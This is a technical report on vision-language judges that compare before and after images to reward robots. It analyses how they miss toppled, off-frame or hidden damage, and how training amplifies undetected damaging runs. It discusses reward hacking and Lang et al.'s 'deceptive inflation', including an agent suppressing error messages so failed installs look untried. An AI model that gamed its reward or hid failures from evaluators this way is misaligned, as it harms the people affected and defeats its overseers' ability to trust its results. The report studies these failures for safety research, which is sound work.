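# Collateral Damage and Off-Frame Changes Missed by Judges That Compare Two Images

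## How a judge turns two images into a reward

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, a number that rises when the robot does better. Engineers have usually written a separate reward for every task. If the task is to put a bowl on a plate, the reward might rise as the bowl gets closer to the plate, with a bonus once the bowl rests on it and the gripper is open. Many research groups now replace these hand-written rules with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The same model can judge a mug on a shelf and a folded towel, because only the instruction changes. A reward model is a model whose score helps to train, select or evaluate a robot's behaviour. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 114 methods that build one on a large pretrained model.

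This report is about one simple design, the two-image judge. It receives an instruction, an image from before an action and an image from after it, and it returns a verdict (did the requested change take place?) or a score. As a function it has three arguments:

verdict or score = J(instruction, before-image, after-image)

If neither image records something, it is not an input to J and can affect the result only through a guess. As a result, a robot can do what the instruction asks but also knock something over, push something out of the camera's view or break something that still looks whole, and J may return the same value as for a clean run.

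The judge needs the before-image because a mug on the shelf in the after-image counts as an achievement only if it was not there already. Liang and colleagues note that a single frame can show whether a scene fits the goal, while a before-after pair can show the direction of change. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this logic in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. For robot tasks, they counted an attempt as successful if their model labelled the first clip a failure and the last clip a success, and they skipped everything in between. Their method is similar to a two-image judge but not quite the same, because each clip was eight frames long and the model judged each one separately.

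Most judges in the literature read more than two images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists before-after comparison as one type of input, alongside single observations, sequences of frames and direct access to a simulator's state. *RoboJev* (2026), for example, describes a success judge that takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera plus the last image from every extra camera. A judge like that may catch the moment a glass tips over, which a two-image judge cannot. But it also has more frames to sort through, so test results for one kind of judge do not necessarily hold for the other.

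The effect of a judge's mistake depends on how its output is used. If a laboratory uses the judge as an evaluator, it reports the share of attempts that pass as the success rate of the policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions. Missing a broken glass then only inflates that rate. If the judge filters data, the recording with the broken glass stays in the collection as an example of good work, and the next policy learns from it. The most demanding use is as a training reward, where a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever scores well. According to Liang and colleagues, selecting among attempts requires only a correct ranking, whereas a training reward has to withstand a policy that optimizes against it.

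### The first and last image of an attempt

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a system called LITEN around a judge of this sort. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model, uses an image of a table to split a long task, such as "empty two of the bowls", into short instructions. A separate policy moves a robot arm for up to 300 time steps to carry out each instruction. GPT-5-mini then acts as the judge.

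The model judges an attempt in up to three queries. In the first, it receives the short instruction and the first and last images of the attempt, and answers whether the robot succeeded. If the robot failed, the model describes what the robot did instead in a second query, then explains why in a third, using its previous answer and the first image. All of this text goes into the planner's prompt for the next attempt. No model's weights change, so the verdict is used for planning, not as a training reward.

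Shah and colleagues' report that two images were "sufficient" applies only to the second query, which asks what went wrong. They had tried video for that query, at several frame rates, and found that their models understood it poorly. Their evidence is also indirect, because the experiments measured whether later plans worked. Over five attempts at each of three tasks, averaged over ten trials, LITEN's success rate kept rising and beat the alternatives. This shows that the feedback was useful to a planner, but not how often the judge's verdicts were wrong. When the experimenters reduced the feedback to success or failure for each instruction, performance was the worst of the variants they compared, yet many reward systems would take only that verdict from such a judge.

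Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the judge noticed a side effect but the attempt still counted as a success. The robot had to stack objects until only three touched the table. It had put a purple cylinder on a green sponge, and while following its next instruction, to put a white egg on the same sponge, it knocked the cylinder back onto the table. The judge described the displaced cylinder in its assessment, but the planner struggled to use this information. Because the instruction was only about the egg, it counted as a success, and the paper classes the episode as a series of successful instructions that led to a failed task. This is a single anecdote, from a task in which the cylinder's position happened to matter for the overall goal. If it hadn't mattered, nothing later in the task would have exposed the problem.

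### A signed score for the change

A yes or no at the end of an attempt gives a learning algorithm little information when most attempts fail. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a vision-language model to score partial progress between two moments. Each query contains the task description, three BEFORE images (from a front camera and one camera on each wrist), three matching AFTER images, and two reference images showing the start and end of the task. The model therefore compares two moments rather than two single images, and the extra cameras improved its accuracy. It returns a whole-number percentage between −100 and +100, which Tan and colleagues call a hop.

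A hop is not the plain difference in progress. Let b be the progress before and a the progress after, both on a scale from 0 (just starting) to 1 (done). Then

hop = (a − b) / (1 − b) if a is at least b

hop = (a − b) / b if a is less than b

The formula divides a gain by the progress still to be made, and a loss by the progress already made. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 covers 0.3 of the remaining 0.6, so the hop is +0.5. Falling from 0.4 to 0.2 loses 0.2 of the 0.4 achieved, so the hop is −0.5. Near the end, even a small step produces a large hop, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 is also +0.5. This scaling keeps a running total built from hops between 0 and 1, because a hop can at most add all the remaining progress or remove all the progress made so far. If a program instead adds up plain differences over a long attempt, small errors accumulate and the total can drift above 1 or below 0.

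The training labels come from the order of states in time. People marked keyframes in recordings of expert runs, a program sampled the same number of states between each pair of neighbouring keyframes, and state number i out of M received a progress value of i/M. A pair of states gives a positive hop in forward order and a negative hop in reverse. This method is inexpensive and scales well (Tan and colleagues made 35 million samples), but a loss in these labels means a return to an earlier stage of a good run. The scale has no separate value for damage such as a glass lying on its side.

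To get from hops to a reward, the system first estimates overall progress in three ways: by chaining hops from state to state, by a hop from the starting state, and by a hop back from the goal. In the basic version it averages the three. The reward for one step is then

reward = c + γa − b

where a and b are now the estimated progress after and before the step, c is 1 once the estimate reaches 0.95 and 0 until then, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, set to 0.98 in the real-robot experiments. A step from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.286, and a slide from 0.4 to 0.2 costs 0.204.

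Tan and colleagues prove that the term γa − b does not change which policy is best. Over a long run, with later steps discounted, its contributions cancel except for a constant that depends only on the starting state. This guards against a known failure, in which a robot hovers near the goal and collects credit for being almost finished. When they removed this safeguard, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. But the proof takes c as given, and c comes from the same model's estimate of progress. If the model estimates progress at 0.95 or above, the robot receives the full bonus, whatever else has happened on the table. The robot also learns quickly from the rewards it receives. After adapting the model with one human demonstration, Tan and colleagues raised a policy's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, roughly an hour on the robot.

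Other groups have built close variants. *Large Reward Models* (2026) includes a model that compares two frames from nearby moments, in random order and sometimes with the first frame of the attempt added, and returns +1, −1 or 0. *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt for GPT-5 to estimate a new progress percentage from the previous view, the current view and the previous estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that local comparisons can miss dependencies across a long task, and that errors build up when a system chains many comparisons.

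### A mug, a glass, a spoon and a latch

The rest of this report uses one invented example. Someone tells a robot to put a mug on a shelf. A single camera faces the scene, and the before-image shows the mug on a table, an upright glass, a spoon near the table's edge and a small cabinet with its door closed. The robot puts the mug on the shelf, but on the way its arm knocks over the glass, which ends up on its side where the camera can see it. The arm also pushes the spoon off the table, and the spoon lands on the floor, below the bottom edge of the picture. Finally, the gripper catches the cabinet and breaks the latch, but the door swings back and looks shut.

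The mug is the target object, the one the robot is instructed to change. The changes to the glass, the spoon and the latch are side effects, which are changes the robot caused that were neither requested in the instruction nor needed for the task. This report calls harmful side effects collateral damage.

The correct answer to LITEN's first query, whether the robot put the mug on the shelf, would be "yes." If a hop model bases its estimate on the mug alone, progress goes from 0 to 1 and the hop is +1. If we treat the whole attempt as a single step, the reward is 1 + 0.98 − 0 = 1.98. A robot that had put the mug away without touching anything else would get the same reward. The three side effects are missing from the score for different reasons, and those reasons determine which remedies can work.

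The change to the glass is *visible but ignored*. The two images differ where the glass is, and a person comparing them would probably see it, but the difference does not affect the judge's output. Perhaps the model did not detect the change, detected it but gave it no weight, or was asked only about the mug. A different question or different training might help, but a second camera would add little because the images already show the change.

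The spoon's movement is an *off-frame change* because the spoon is outside the camera's view in the after-image. A careful judge could notice that the spoon is in the before-image but missing from the after-image and infer that something had happened, but not whether the spoon was on the floor, behind the mug or in the gripper. If the robot had kicked over a vase that was out of view from the start, neither image would show any trace of it. A camera with a wider or different view could show what happened in both cases.

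The broken latch is a *hidden* change. The door looks the same before and after from every angle, so adding cameras does not help. Detecting the break requires someone to pull on the door or a sensor other than a camera. Tan and colleagues propose, as future work, adding sound to their reward model because vision can miss the "click" of a latch. They mean a latch that the robot is supposed to close. Vision can also miss a latch that the robot breaks by accident, and in that case nobody has told the system to listen for it.

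All of these changes are still visible when the camera takes the after-image, but many accidents are over by then. In one LITEN attempt, a can of pineapple slices came to rest partly on top of another can and then fell back to the table. From the two images alone, the judge could tell that the can had moved, but not how. A glass that wobbles and settles upright leaves even less evidence. Judging such brief events requires video, and this report does not cover them.

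A judge should not react to every difference between its images. Two photographs of the same table taken a minute apart differ in many harmless ways. The daylight and shadows shift, and the robot's arm is almost never in the same place. A judge that penalized the robot for these differences would be useless as a reward, so designers try to make judges ignore them. Du and colleagues wanted a detector that stays reliable when the camera moves or new objects enter the scene. Tan and colleagues included many kinds of robot in their training data so that the model would focus on the state of objects and not on the robot's motion. *Large Reward Models* has its comparator write a short physical comparison first, so that the reward depends on "task-relevant object interactions" and not on low-level visual changes.

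A toppled glass can count as either relevant or irrelevant under a prompt like Robo-Dopamine's. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore lighting, colour shifts and "background clutter" that do not affect task success, and the mug is on the shelf whether or not the glass is standing. But the prompt also lists the absence of collisions among its criteria, and a collision in any one view overrides the other evidence if it invalidates success. A model could therefore follow the prompt and either lower the robot's score for the glass or ignore it.

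## Why a missed change earns no penalty

A different prompt might get a judge to penalize the toppled glass, but no prompt could get it to penalize the broken latch, because the two images it compares don't show that damage.

### Two end states, one pair of images

Let s₀ be the complete physical state of the scene before the robot acts, and s the complete state afterwards, including everything inside, behind and outside what the camera shows. The camera turns a state into an image, O(s). The reward is then

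reward = J(instruction, O(s₀), O(s))

If two runs start from the same state and the latch breaks in only one of them, the door can still look shut in both. The after-images are then identical, so J has the same three arguments for both runs and returns the same number. J includes the prompt and the model's size, training and any reasoning it writes out before answering. Changing any of these produces a different function of the same three arguments, which must still give both runs the same reward.

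In practice, two photographs never match pixel for pixel, and many models vary their answers at random, but this noise doesn't lead to a penalty for a broken latch if it is unrelated to the latch. Intact and broken latches then produce the same distribution of images and scores, and therefore the same average reward. A hairline crack that alters a few pixels is different, because a sharper camera or a better model could detect it.

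The judge can still apply an average penalty. Suppose the latch is broken in 30% of the runs that end with this pair of images, and a broken latch should carry a penalty of 1. A judge given that rate could subtract 0.3 from every such run. The penalty would be 0.3 too high for the careful runs and 0.7 too low for the others, and because it is the same for both, it would not lead the learning algorithm to favour one kind of run over the other. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly shows that, for policies that act on incomplete observations, more accurate representations cannot remove the loss that comes from missing information. The loss arises only when the hidden difference matters to the decision, so the identical images do no harm if nobody cares whether the latch works.

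This argument applies to comparing two images, not to observation in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out that some reward based on a robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. That reward would score the robot's whole history by what it implies about the state of the world. They add that such a reward is often too hard to use because it involves complicated long-term dependencies. For the latch, the evidence might be a jolt in the arm's motors or the door swinging open an hour later, and a two-image judge receives neither.

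The toppled glass is visible in the after-image, so if J ignores it, either the question didn't cover it or the model failed to perceive it. Rewording the question can fix only the first problem. A model with perfect perception should answer "yes" when asked whether the mug is on the shelf, both for a clean run and for one with a toppled glass. If the question is instead whether the robot moved the mug without disturbing anything else, the model should answer "yes" for the clean run and "no" for the other, so a wrong answer points to a perception error.

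The spoon is a middle case, because a judge can notice that it is missing but can't tell what happened to it. If the robot had pushed a drinking glass off the table, the after-image would be the same whether the glass had landed on a cushion or shattered, so the judge would have to give both outcomes the same reward. A penalty for missing objects could also apply to a careful run in which the mug just hides the spoon. A vase that was never in the frame is like the latch, because the images are the same whether the vase is standing or broken.

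### Indifference to whatever the reward leaves out

A judge that sees everything on the table can produce a reward that depends only on the mug. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only the box earns reward, they argue, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They warn that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and that a robot maximizing it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

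A reward that ignores damage favours neither the careful route nor the careless one if both take equally long and work equally well. But exact ties are unusual. Learning algorithms typically discount later rewards, and with the factor of 0.98 that Tan and colleagues used on real robots, reaching the shelf one step sooner makes the final bonus worth about 2% more. If the shorter route goes through the glass, the reward favours that route, because hitting the glass carries no penalty.

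Amodei and colleagues accept that a penalty for knocking over the vase works if the designer has thought of the vase, but a room contains many other things a robot could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and the designer may not be able to list them all. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the state of a room before the robot arrives may already reflect what people want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made the example into a small test environment, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban, in which an agent can cause irreversible side effects.

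The box and the vase are a thought experiment, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of the claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and a shared limit means that raising one eventually requires lowering another. The robot's reward rises with some of these attributes and leaves out the others. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, which would increase its reward, so the state would not be final. Under further conditions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the overall loss can be arbitrarily large.

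Two of the theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to a two-image judge. First, every attribute in the model competes with every other. This is realistic for a glass in the robot's path, since going around it takes time, but not for a vase in a corner that the robot never visits. Second, the reward in the model keeps rising as the rewarded attributes improve, whereas a yes-or-no verdict can't improve once the mug is on the shelf. So the theorem does not imply that such a judge will make a robot break everything in the room. The danger is greatest where breaking something makes success quicker or more likely.

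### Evaluators who see part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, when the human evaluator has an incomplete view. The evaluator compares two runs at a time but sees only a sequence of observations, while the policy has access to the full state. The evaluator uses the observations to form a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The learning algorithm treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything.

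Lang and colleagues call the average true value of a policy's runs J (not to be confused with the judge above) and their average apparent value J_obs. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and comparisons are unlimited, this kind of training favours the policy with the highest J_obs. They then split the evaluator's mistakes in two. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over a policy's runs, this gives

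J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

When the policy that looks best and the policy that is best are each suboptimal by the other's standard, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case "deceptive inflation" and the second, where a policy gives up true value to make a better impression, "overjustification". "Deceptive" here means only that the evaluator's overestimation and the apparent value both increase, and the robot doesn't need to intend to deceive.

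Suppose that a working latch is worth as much as a mug on the shelf. A gentle policy shelves the mug in 90% of runs and never breaks the latch, so its apparent and true values are both 0.9. A rough policy shelves the mug every time but breaks the latch in half its runs, so its apparent value is 1.0 and its true value is 0.5. Training favours the rough policy, and the average overestimation rises from 0 to 0.5. Lang and colleagues' evaluators are people who see a sequence of observations, while a two-image judge is a model that sees only the start and the end. But the true value can be subtracted from any score on the same scale, including this judge's.

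Lang and colleagues' simplest example involves a software agent installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. A person then reads the log. If an attempt fails with the messages suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. When the reader isn't suspicious enough of an empty log, training favours suppressing the errors. In their simulations, the agent switched to this behaviour exactly where their theory predicted.

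They also asked whether a learning algorithm could correct for the evaluator's limited view if it knew exactly what the evaluator would believe after each observation. In three of four small test cases, this knowledge led to the best policy where ordinary training had not. But it isn't always enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not messages were suppressed, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for those two outcomes, and no amount of feedback can establish the value of each. The same applies to a shut door whose latch could be intact or broken.

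The one exception is an evaluator that knows exactly how the current policy behaves and reasons perfectly. For this evaluator, the apparent and true values would agree on average, even with no observations. Such a judge could deduct the right average amount for broken latches without ever seeing one. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the judge would need a new breakage rate every time training changed the policy. Their main model is also idealized, since it assumes that people implicitly calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. The theorem shows that one of two failures must occur, but not how large it will be.

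### How training changes the share of damaging runs

A standard formula allows a rough estimate of the size. Many training methods penalize a policy for departing from the one it started as. They look for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(new policy, initial policy)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of departing. A small β allows large changes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that in the best policy under this objective,

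new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Their subject is language models, but *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole runs of an agent. It rewrites the objective as a constant, β log Z, minus β times the divergence between the new policy and the one given by the formula. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies match.

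The penalty keeps tied runs in the proportions they had before training. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the runs with the highest reward, and if a careful run and a damaging run tied for first place, any split between them would be equally good.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to classes of robot run in *CRITICHACK* and tested its predictions by training policies. Their main reward model takes eight frames as input, but the formula uses only the score, so it works the same way for a two-image judge.

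The following numbers are invented for illustration. Before training, 10% of a robot's runs are careful successes, 20% are damaging successes (the mug reaches the shelf but the glass falls over) and 70% are harmless failures. The judge looks only at the mug, so both kinds of success earn 1 and failures earn 0. Let β be 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, and the weights are

careful successes: 0.10 × 7.39 = 0.739

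damaging successes: 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.478

harmless failures: 0.70 × 1 = 0.700

They add up to 2.917, and dividing by this total gives 25% careful successes, 51% damaging successes and 24% failures. Damaging successes have risen from a fifth of all runs to about half, although the judge never preferred them to careful ones. There are still two damaging successes for every careful one, as there were before training, but both kinds have grown at the expense of failures. Someone who watched only the success rate would see it rise from 30% to 76%.

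Damage does not always increase. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a study of chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, derives an exact condition for when a behaviour becomes more common. In the notation used here, this happens if and only if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the runs that show the behaviour than among the rest. In the example, the averages are 7.39 and 1.80. When a judge gives 1 for any success and 0 for any failure, damage grows if it is more common among successes than among failures. A clumsy robot might do most of its damage while failing. Suppose it starts with 25% careful successes, 5% damaging successes, 30% damaging failures and 40% harmless failures. By the same formula, damage falls from 35% of runs to 23%, even though the judge still detects none of it.

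Selection can have the same effect without any training. If a laboratory lets the first robot make four attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Two thirds of the successes are damaging, so the laboratory keeps a damaging attempt 51% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that picking the best of several candidates amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the top scores.

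Now suppose the judge subtracts 1 whenever it detects damage. Defining damage for this penalty is a separate problem, but assume it is solved. If the judge detects damage with probability d, a success that causes damage has an expected reward of 1 − d.

| Chance of detecting damage | Careful successes | Damaging successes | Harmless failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 70% |
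| 0% | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| 71% | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| 100% | 45% | 12% | 43% |

If the judge detects 30% of damage, training still raises the share of runs with damage from 20% to 36%. The judge has to detect about 71% to keep that share at 20%. Even perfect detection only reduces it to 12%, because a penalty of 1 gives a successful run that causes damage the same reward as a failed run that causes none, and training with this β does not eliminate failures either.

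These figures assume that every damaging run has the same chance of detection. That is optimistic with a fixed camera, because a glass that falls in plain view may get a penalty every time, while one that rolls out of the frame never does. If 30% of damaging runs always receive the penalty and the other 70% never do, damage rises to 43% instead of 36%, and the break-even point moves from 71% to 87.5%. At that point, damage makes up 20% of runs both before and after training, but undetected damage rises from 2.5% of runs to about 10%, and detected damage falls by the same amount.

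False alarms add to the problem. If misses are random and the judge detects 71% of damage but also reports damage in 10% of careful successes, the share of damaging runs ends up at about 22%.

The example also assumes that the judge is always right about the mug and that training reaches the exact optimum. But *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many common algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, optimize approximations of the objective. The formula also treats the policy as if it could choose among complete runs, although whether a glass tips over depends partly on luck. It can only change the proportions of things the robot already does, so if the initial policy never pushes broken glass out of view, the formula gives that behaviour a probability of zero after training too. Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description because training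 a full policy also creates new behaviour.

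## Tests of what image judges notice

To test directly whether judges notice collateral damage, a researcher could collect images of a robot before and after it puts a mug on a shelf, have it also knock over a glass in half of the pairs, and count how often a judge reports the glass. Liang and colleagues compare thirteen benchmarks for robotic reward models, including their own, and list what each one measures. The list includes task success, progress, the ranking of attempts, the order of shuffled frames and the effect of rewording an instruction, but not the share of damage to other objects that a judge detects.

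These benchmarks therefore don't measure how often a judge would detect the toppled glass. They do measure related abilities, such as noticing that a robot has undone its own work or put an object in the wrong place. A judge that often misses things its prompt tells it to look for is unlikely to be reliable on damage the prompt doesn't mention.

### Two frames, one second apart

Liang and colleagues built their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each run. Annotators went through the runs frame by frame and marked when the robot completed, failed or undid a step. A program then turned these marks into a score for the state of the task over time. If the robot puts a book on a shelf and later knocks it off, the score rises and then falls.

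The tests covered 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one decision model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The general-purpose models received two kinds of query. A Pair query contains two images taken one second apart, labelled BEFORE and AFTER, and the model must answer +1 if the robot is closer to completing the task or −1 if further away. A Sequence query contains one image per second from the whole video, typically about 15, and the model estimates how complete the task is in each image, from 0 to 100. A drop in the estimate from one image to the next counts as a reported loss.

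A Pair query gives the model the same kind of input as a two-image judge, but the images are neighbours in the video, one second apart, rather than the first and last images of an attempt. Much less changes in one second than over a whole attempt, and the arm may still be hiding the object it is moving, whereas it has often moved out of the way by the end of an attempt. Results for one kind of pair may therefore not hold for the other.

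The wording of the Pair prompt also affects whether a model reports side effects. Its instructions are to consider the task-relevant objects, how they relate to the goal and any progress the robot has lost, and to "ignore appearance changes that do not affect the task." The prompt doesn't mention collisions, so a model that follows it would leave the toppled glass out of its answer. Robo-Dopamine's prompt has a similar line about appearance changes but does mention collisions.

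Liang and colleagues used the video frames to get 17,381 one-second steps in which the state of the task changed. The state got worse in 1,702 of them. Falling recall is the share of these declines that a model reports, and falling precision is the share of its reported declines that are real. The table gives both for four of the general-purpose models.

| Model | Pair recall | Pair precision | Sequence recall | Sequence precision |
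|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.244 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.384 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.237 | 0.697 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.442 |

At these rates, GPT-6.1 Sol would catch about 600 of the 1,702 losses and raise about 1,250 false alarms with Pair queries, compared with about 415 losses and 150 false alarms with Sequence queries. All seven general-purpose models gained precision and lost recall when they switched from Pair to Sequence queries. Liang and colleagues suggest that a Pair query exposes local changes, whether real or spurious, while a Sequence query smooths them over the whole video. But the answer format changes too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having only two images. In a Sequence query, a model can give two neighbouring images the same score, which the test counts as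 a miss. The general-purpose models did this in 16% to 61% of the steps.

Some of the specialized models also compare two moments. The smallest version of Robo-Dopamine, the model that scores progress in hops, caught 40% of the losses, but only 13.5% of the losses it reported were real. If it had reported losses at random, 9.8% would have been real. The test put Robo-Dopamine at a disadvantage, because the model takes images from three cameras and received the same image for all three. The two-frame comparator from *Large Reward Models* caught 75% of losses, but only 7% of its reports were correct. Its frames were only about a thirtieth of a second apart, so very little visibly changed between them.

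A recall of around 35% is low for a reward. In the training example above, the judge had to detect about 71% of damaging successes to stop them from becoming more common. Nobody knows whether a judge would detect a toppled glass at the same rate as a loss of task progress. But the Pair prompt includes instructions to look for lost progress and ignore changes that don't affect the task, so the rate for the glass could well be lower.

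### Which losses judges detect

Most of the losses in the benchmark are small and local. About 51% come at the end of a failed attempt, and 41% follow a drop or a failed release. Only 54 occur after the robot puts something in the wrong place, and only 66, from seven runs, undo something the robot had already achieved.

The general-purpose models were much better at detecting losses after drops than after wrong placements. With Pair queries, they caught between 4% and 35% of the wrong placements, and no model's rate was more than four percentage points above its rate of reporting losses in general. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the location against the instruction. In one run, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate to full completion.

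The instruction contains the information a judge needs to notice a wrong basket, but "Put the mug on the shelf" gives it nothing to check the glass against. A judge might still recognize a glass on its side as an accident, since it looks more like a drop than like a tidy placement in the wrong basket. The benchmark can't show how often this would happen.

Liang and colleagues also gave evaluators narrower instructions for parts of the same run, and compared 322 cases in which the narrower task was complete but the full task was not. With Sequence queries, the general-purpose models gave more credit under the narrower instruction in 68% to 90% of these cases, depending on the model. A reward model should do this, because one finished step is a full success if nobody asked for the others. But a judge that scores only the requested task would also leave out the glass. The Robo-Dopamine models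 gave more credit in only 29% to 38% of cases, which counts against them in this test and doesn't mean that they were checking the rest of the table.

### The shelf that fell over

In one run, a robot's task was to put books back on a shelf. It had completed two of the four steps when it swept the shelf and a shelved book off the table, 19.6 seconds into the video. The reference score for the state of the task dropped to zero.

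Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators for this run. Five evaluators' scores fell to 0.05 or below by the end. Flora-Rewarder, one of the strongest specialized models at ranking finished runs, stayed near 0.5. PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell, even though VLAC-Cut had the best overall balance of falling recall and precision among the specialized single-camera models. All nine evaluators used frames from throughout the video, so the run doesn't show how a judge would have scored the first and last images alone. It is also a single example, which Liang and colleagues chose from runs with many reversals.

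The accident looks like collateral damage, but it lowered the reference score only because it undid the robot's own work. If the robot had knocked over an unrelated shelf while putting away a mug, the state of the task would not have changed under the benchmark's rules. The direction test skips such steps, so a judge would get no credit for noticing the fallen shelf. If the mug had reached its place during the same second, the correct answer would have been +1, and a judge that answered −1 because of the shelf would have been marked wrong. No experiment tested this case, but it follows from how the benchmark assigns its labels.

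Judges did better when they compared whole runs. In 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues picked the run with the highest final score from each evaluator. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this was the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. They also ranked all runs by final score and kept the top tenth. With the specialized model Robometer, every run they kept was fully complete.

Giving a final score is closer to what a two-image judge does than scoring each second is, although these evaluators again had frames from the whole video. The results suggest that some judges are good enough to select data when only the task matters. But "fully complete" refers only to the steps in the instruction, so Robometer's perfect result doesn't rule out damage in the runs it kept.

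### When the camera does not show the outcome

For an off-frame change such as the spoon on the floor, it matters whether a judge can detect that it lacks information. Liang and colleagues labelled every video by whether the camera shows enough to judge the task. It does in 715 videos, shows only part of the evidence in 374, and shows too little in 28.

The researchers then compared each evaluator's results on 347 videos with a limited view to its results on a better view of the same run. They used Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for gains and another for losses, then averages the two. A program that always answers "closer to completion" scores 0.474 on the whole benchmark because about nine in ten changes are gains. The limited view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators in this comparison. The drop was at least 0.04 for 15 of them, and the largest was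 0.129.

A further 22 videos showed no evidence of the task. With Pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still answered that the robot had made progress in 55% to 99% of the steps, depending on the model. Their Macro-F1 was between 0.41 and 0.53, close to the 0.484 that always answering "closer" would have scored on these videos.

The models may still have noticed the missing evidence. The Pair prompt told them to choose the better-supported direction if the images were ambiguous, and it allowed no third answer. With Sequence queries, the same models kept their estimates almost constant and reported gains in at most 7.2% of the steps. Liang and colleagues consider a constant estimate correct when the task is out of view, although their direction test counts it as an error. None of the interfaces they tested let an evaluator report insufficient evidence. Extra cameras helped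 some evaluators recover what one view had hidden, but this doesn't help a judge with a single camera decide when to withhold its verdict.

In these tests, the camera didn't show the outcome the judge had to assess. One robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera's view but 0.04 from the wrist camera's view, which faced the front of the drawer and didn't show the placement. The low score was wrong, but it would at least prevent a robot from getting credit for something no image showed.

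A judge has no such reason for caution in the spoon case, because the camera shows the mug on the shelf. The view is sufficient by the benchmark's definition, so the judge can confidently answer "yes." Adding "not enough evidence" as a possible answer would therefore make no difference unless the question also covered the rest of the scene.

### Verdicts from first and last frames

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested verdicts on whole attempts. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They kept the original data providers' labels. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

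The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model, averaged 0.75. These models are older than some that Liang and colleagues tested, so current models may do better.

For 12 of the 14 sources, the models had a video or frames from throughout the attempt. The other two sources provide only start and end frames, from each of three cameras in UR5-Fail and from a single camera in BridgeDataV2-Fail. BridgeDataV2-Fail is therefore an almost exact test of a two-image judge, at least of whether it can tell if the robot did what it was told.

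| Model | Average over 13 sources | UR5-Fail (six images) | BridgeDataV2-Fail (two images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

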